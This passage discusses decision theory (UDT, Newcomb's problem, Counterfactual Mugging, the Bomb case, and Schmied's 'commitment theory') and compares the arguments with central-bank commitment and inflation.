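UDT gives a central bank an advantage only when no law binds the bank and people can recognize that it follows UDT. Recognizing this is difficult, because a bank that planned to inflate would be just as willing to announce that it followed UDT, and a governor's reasoning is harder to check than a law.

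### A reasoner who may be inside the prediction

Some writers argue that even a causal reasoner should take one box, because she can't be sure where she is. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the player in such detail that the simulated player can't tell that she is not the real one. If she is in the simulation, her choice determines whether the real box gets filled. Cooper and colleagues work out the result for someone who thinks the two possibilities equally likely and cares about the real player's winnings. Taking one box gains her

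½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

She doesn't need to think a simulation that likely. A probability of about one in a thousand is enough.

Suppose the predictor is right only 75% of the time. It tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the box with probability one half, and on tails, it simulates the player and fills the box if the simulated player takes only one box. In advance, the expected payoff is $750,000 from taking one box and $251,000 from taking both, a difference of $499,000.

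A player in front of the boxes must decide how to assign probabilities to the occasions on which she might be choosing, as the absent-minded driver must. If she treats all three occasions as equally likely, she is simulated with probability 1/3, and by causal reasoning she gains about $332,667 from taking one box. If she instead gives heads and tails equal weight and divides the tails half between its two occasions, she is simulated with probability 1/4 and gains $249,250. Both calculations favor one box, but only the first matches the plan exactly, because multiplying $332,667 by the average of 1.5 occasions gives the plan's gain of $499,000.

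The idea also works for Counterfactual Mugging. Suppose that on tails the predictor simulates the player being shown heads. When she sees heads, she is equally likely to be real or simulated. Paying costs her $100 if she is real and earns the real player $10,000 if she is simulated, for an average gain of $4,950.

To see how far the method extends, Cooper and colleagues tested it on a more complicated case with twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora is woken twice, with no memory of the first time, and chooses each time whether to cooperate or defect. Dorothea chooses once. If Theodora cooperates both times, Dorothea gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Theodora defects at least once, Dorothea gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting.

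In one version, Theodora behaves as if she simulated Dorothea three times on each awakening and, five times out of six, did what the majority of the simulations did. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated. Three policies then satisfy a causal reasoner who expects to follow them: never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time, and cooperating about 88% of the time. The 88% policy is the best available, worth about 2.19, but the 36% policy is the worst, worth about 1.68. As with the driver, the best plan always passes the causal test, but very bad plans may pass it too.

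The method has other limits. Exact simulation models exist only when the other party's behavior could result from sampling the player's choices a fixed number of times. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to behavior that depends smoothly on her policy, and can approximate any behavior that depends on it continuously. If the behavior jumps as her policy changes, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs about where one is will always lead a causal reasoner to the best policy. The method also requires separate choices to be independent random draws.

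In Nozick's original problem, the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it foresees that the player will choose at random. The chance that the box is full therefore jumps from 0 to 1 when the player becomes certain to take only that box.

The argument is most convincing for a computer program that someone else can run. It is harder to apply to a central bank, because a bond trader who forecasts an interest-rate decision does not create a simulated governor who could mistake herself for the real one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the player might identify with anything that is sure to act as she does, even if nobody simulates her. But the public's forecast of a central bank is rarely sure to match what the bank does.

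### Is it rational to keep to the policy?

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky argues for taking one box on the grounds that "Rational agents should WIN" and that the people who take one box are the ones who leave with the money. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* answers that the predictor rewards a disposition, and that a reward for having a disposition doesn't make the resulting act reasonable. The player who takes both boxes need not envy the other player's choice. She would like to have had the other player's disposition when the predictor made its prediction, and then to have taken both boxes anyway.

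The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In the theory he criticizes, a close relative of UDT, an agent considers what would happen if the theory itself recommended each act. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, once, and you will never face anything similar again. Under functional decision theory, you should not pay, because people who would refuse are less likely to get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

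Schwarz does dispute which agent does better. Of two people already facing the blackmailer, the one who pays does better than the one who refuses, unless we also count the blackmail that never happens to the refuser. Schwarz accepts that someone designing an agent should count this, but then the best design depends on the environment. For example, a designer would be wise not to build an agent that follows functional decision theory if somebody set out to punish such agents.

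Schwarz would rather change the agent's desires than the theory of rationality. Someone too proud to give in to blackmail will refuse, and someone who cares about her twin will cooperate with her in the prisoner's dilemma. Rogoff's central banker and Frank's honest partner also act as they do because of what they want. Changing desires in this way would not make anyone take one box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks predictors like the one in that problem hardly ever occur in a world like ours.

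The philosopher William MacAskill devised a harsher test, called Bomb. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* discusses a version in which you must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box covers your home in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb if a predictor predicted that you would take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and you see a bomb in the left-hand box.

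The policy of taking the left-hand box almost always spares you the cleaning, at a minute risk of death. If that risk seemed worth taking beforehand, UDT recommends taking that box even when you see a bomb in it. Its defenders can correctly say that people with this policy almost never see a bomb, but that doesn't help the person who does.

Schmied suggests that both sides could agree about what to do if they stopped arguing about the word "rational". Nearly everyone accepts that committing in advance to refuse blackmail would be good. One could therefore make a single general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied calls the study of what this covers *commitment theory*. On this view, someone who takes the bomb is keeping her earlier commitment, and decision theorists can still call the act irrational.

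Philosophers had already proposed similar ideas. Schmied mentions Edward McClennen's *resolute choice*, on which it is rational to carry out a plan even after it has become harmful, and Christopher Meacham's rule of doing what you would have bound yourself to do. In a comment below the post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran separates the question of which act is rational from the question of which method of deciding is rational. The best method may recommend an act that is not rational, just as the best moral rules may sometimes forbid the best act.

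This division seems sensible, but it gives the agent two answers and only one choice. A defender of UDT can reply that a theory of rational choice should determine which answer to act on. Schmied does not think the compromise ultimately succeeds either, because showing that taking the bomb is *correct* requires defending claims about alternative realities or about what an agent is.

Commitment theory may also cover less than UDT does. Another commenter argues that an agent deciding today would want to ignore only what it learns from now on. If a predictor has already examined the agent, a new commitment can't change the prediction, so a causal reasoner has no reason to make its commitment cover that case. Schmied thinks this gap hardly matters for people, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough. But the public has been forecasting central banks' behavior for years, and the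 ordinary commitment plan exploits those existing forecasts by starting with a burst of inflation.
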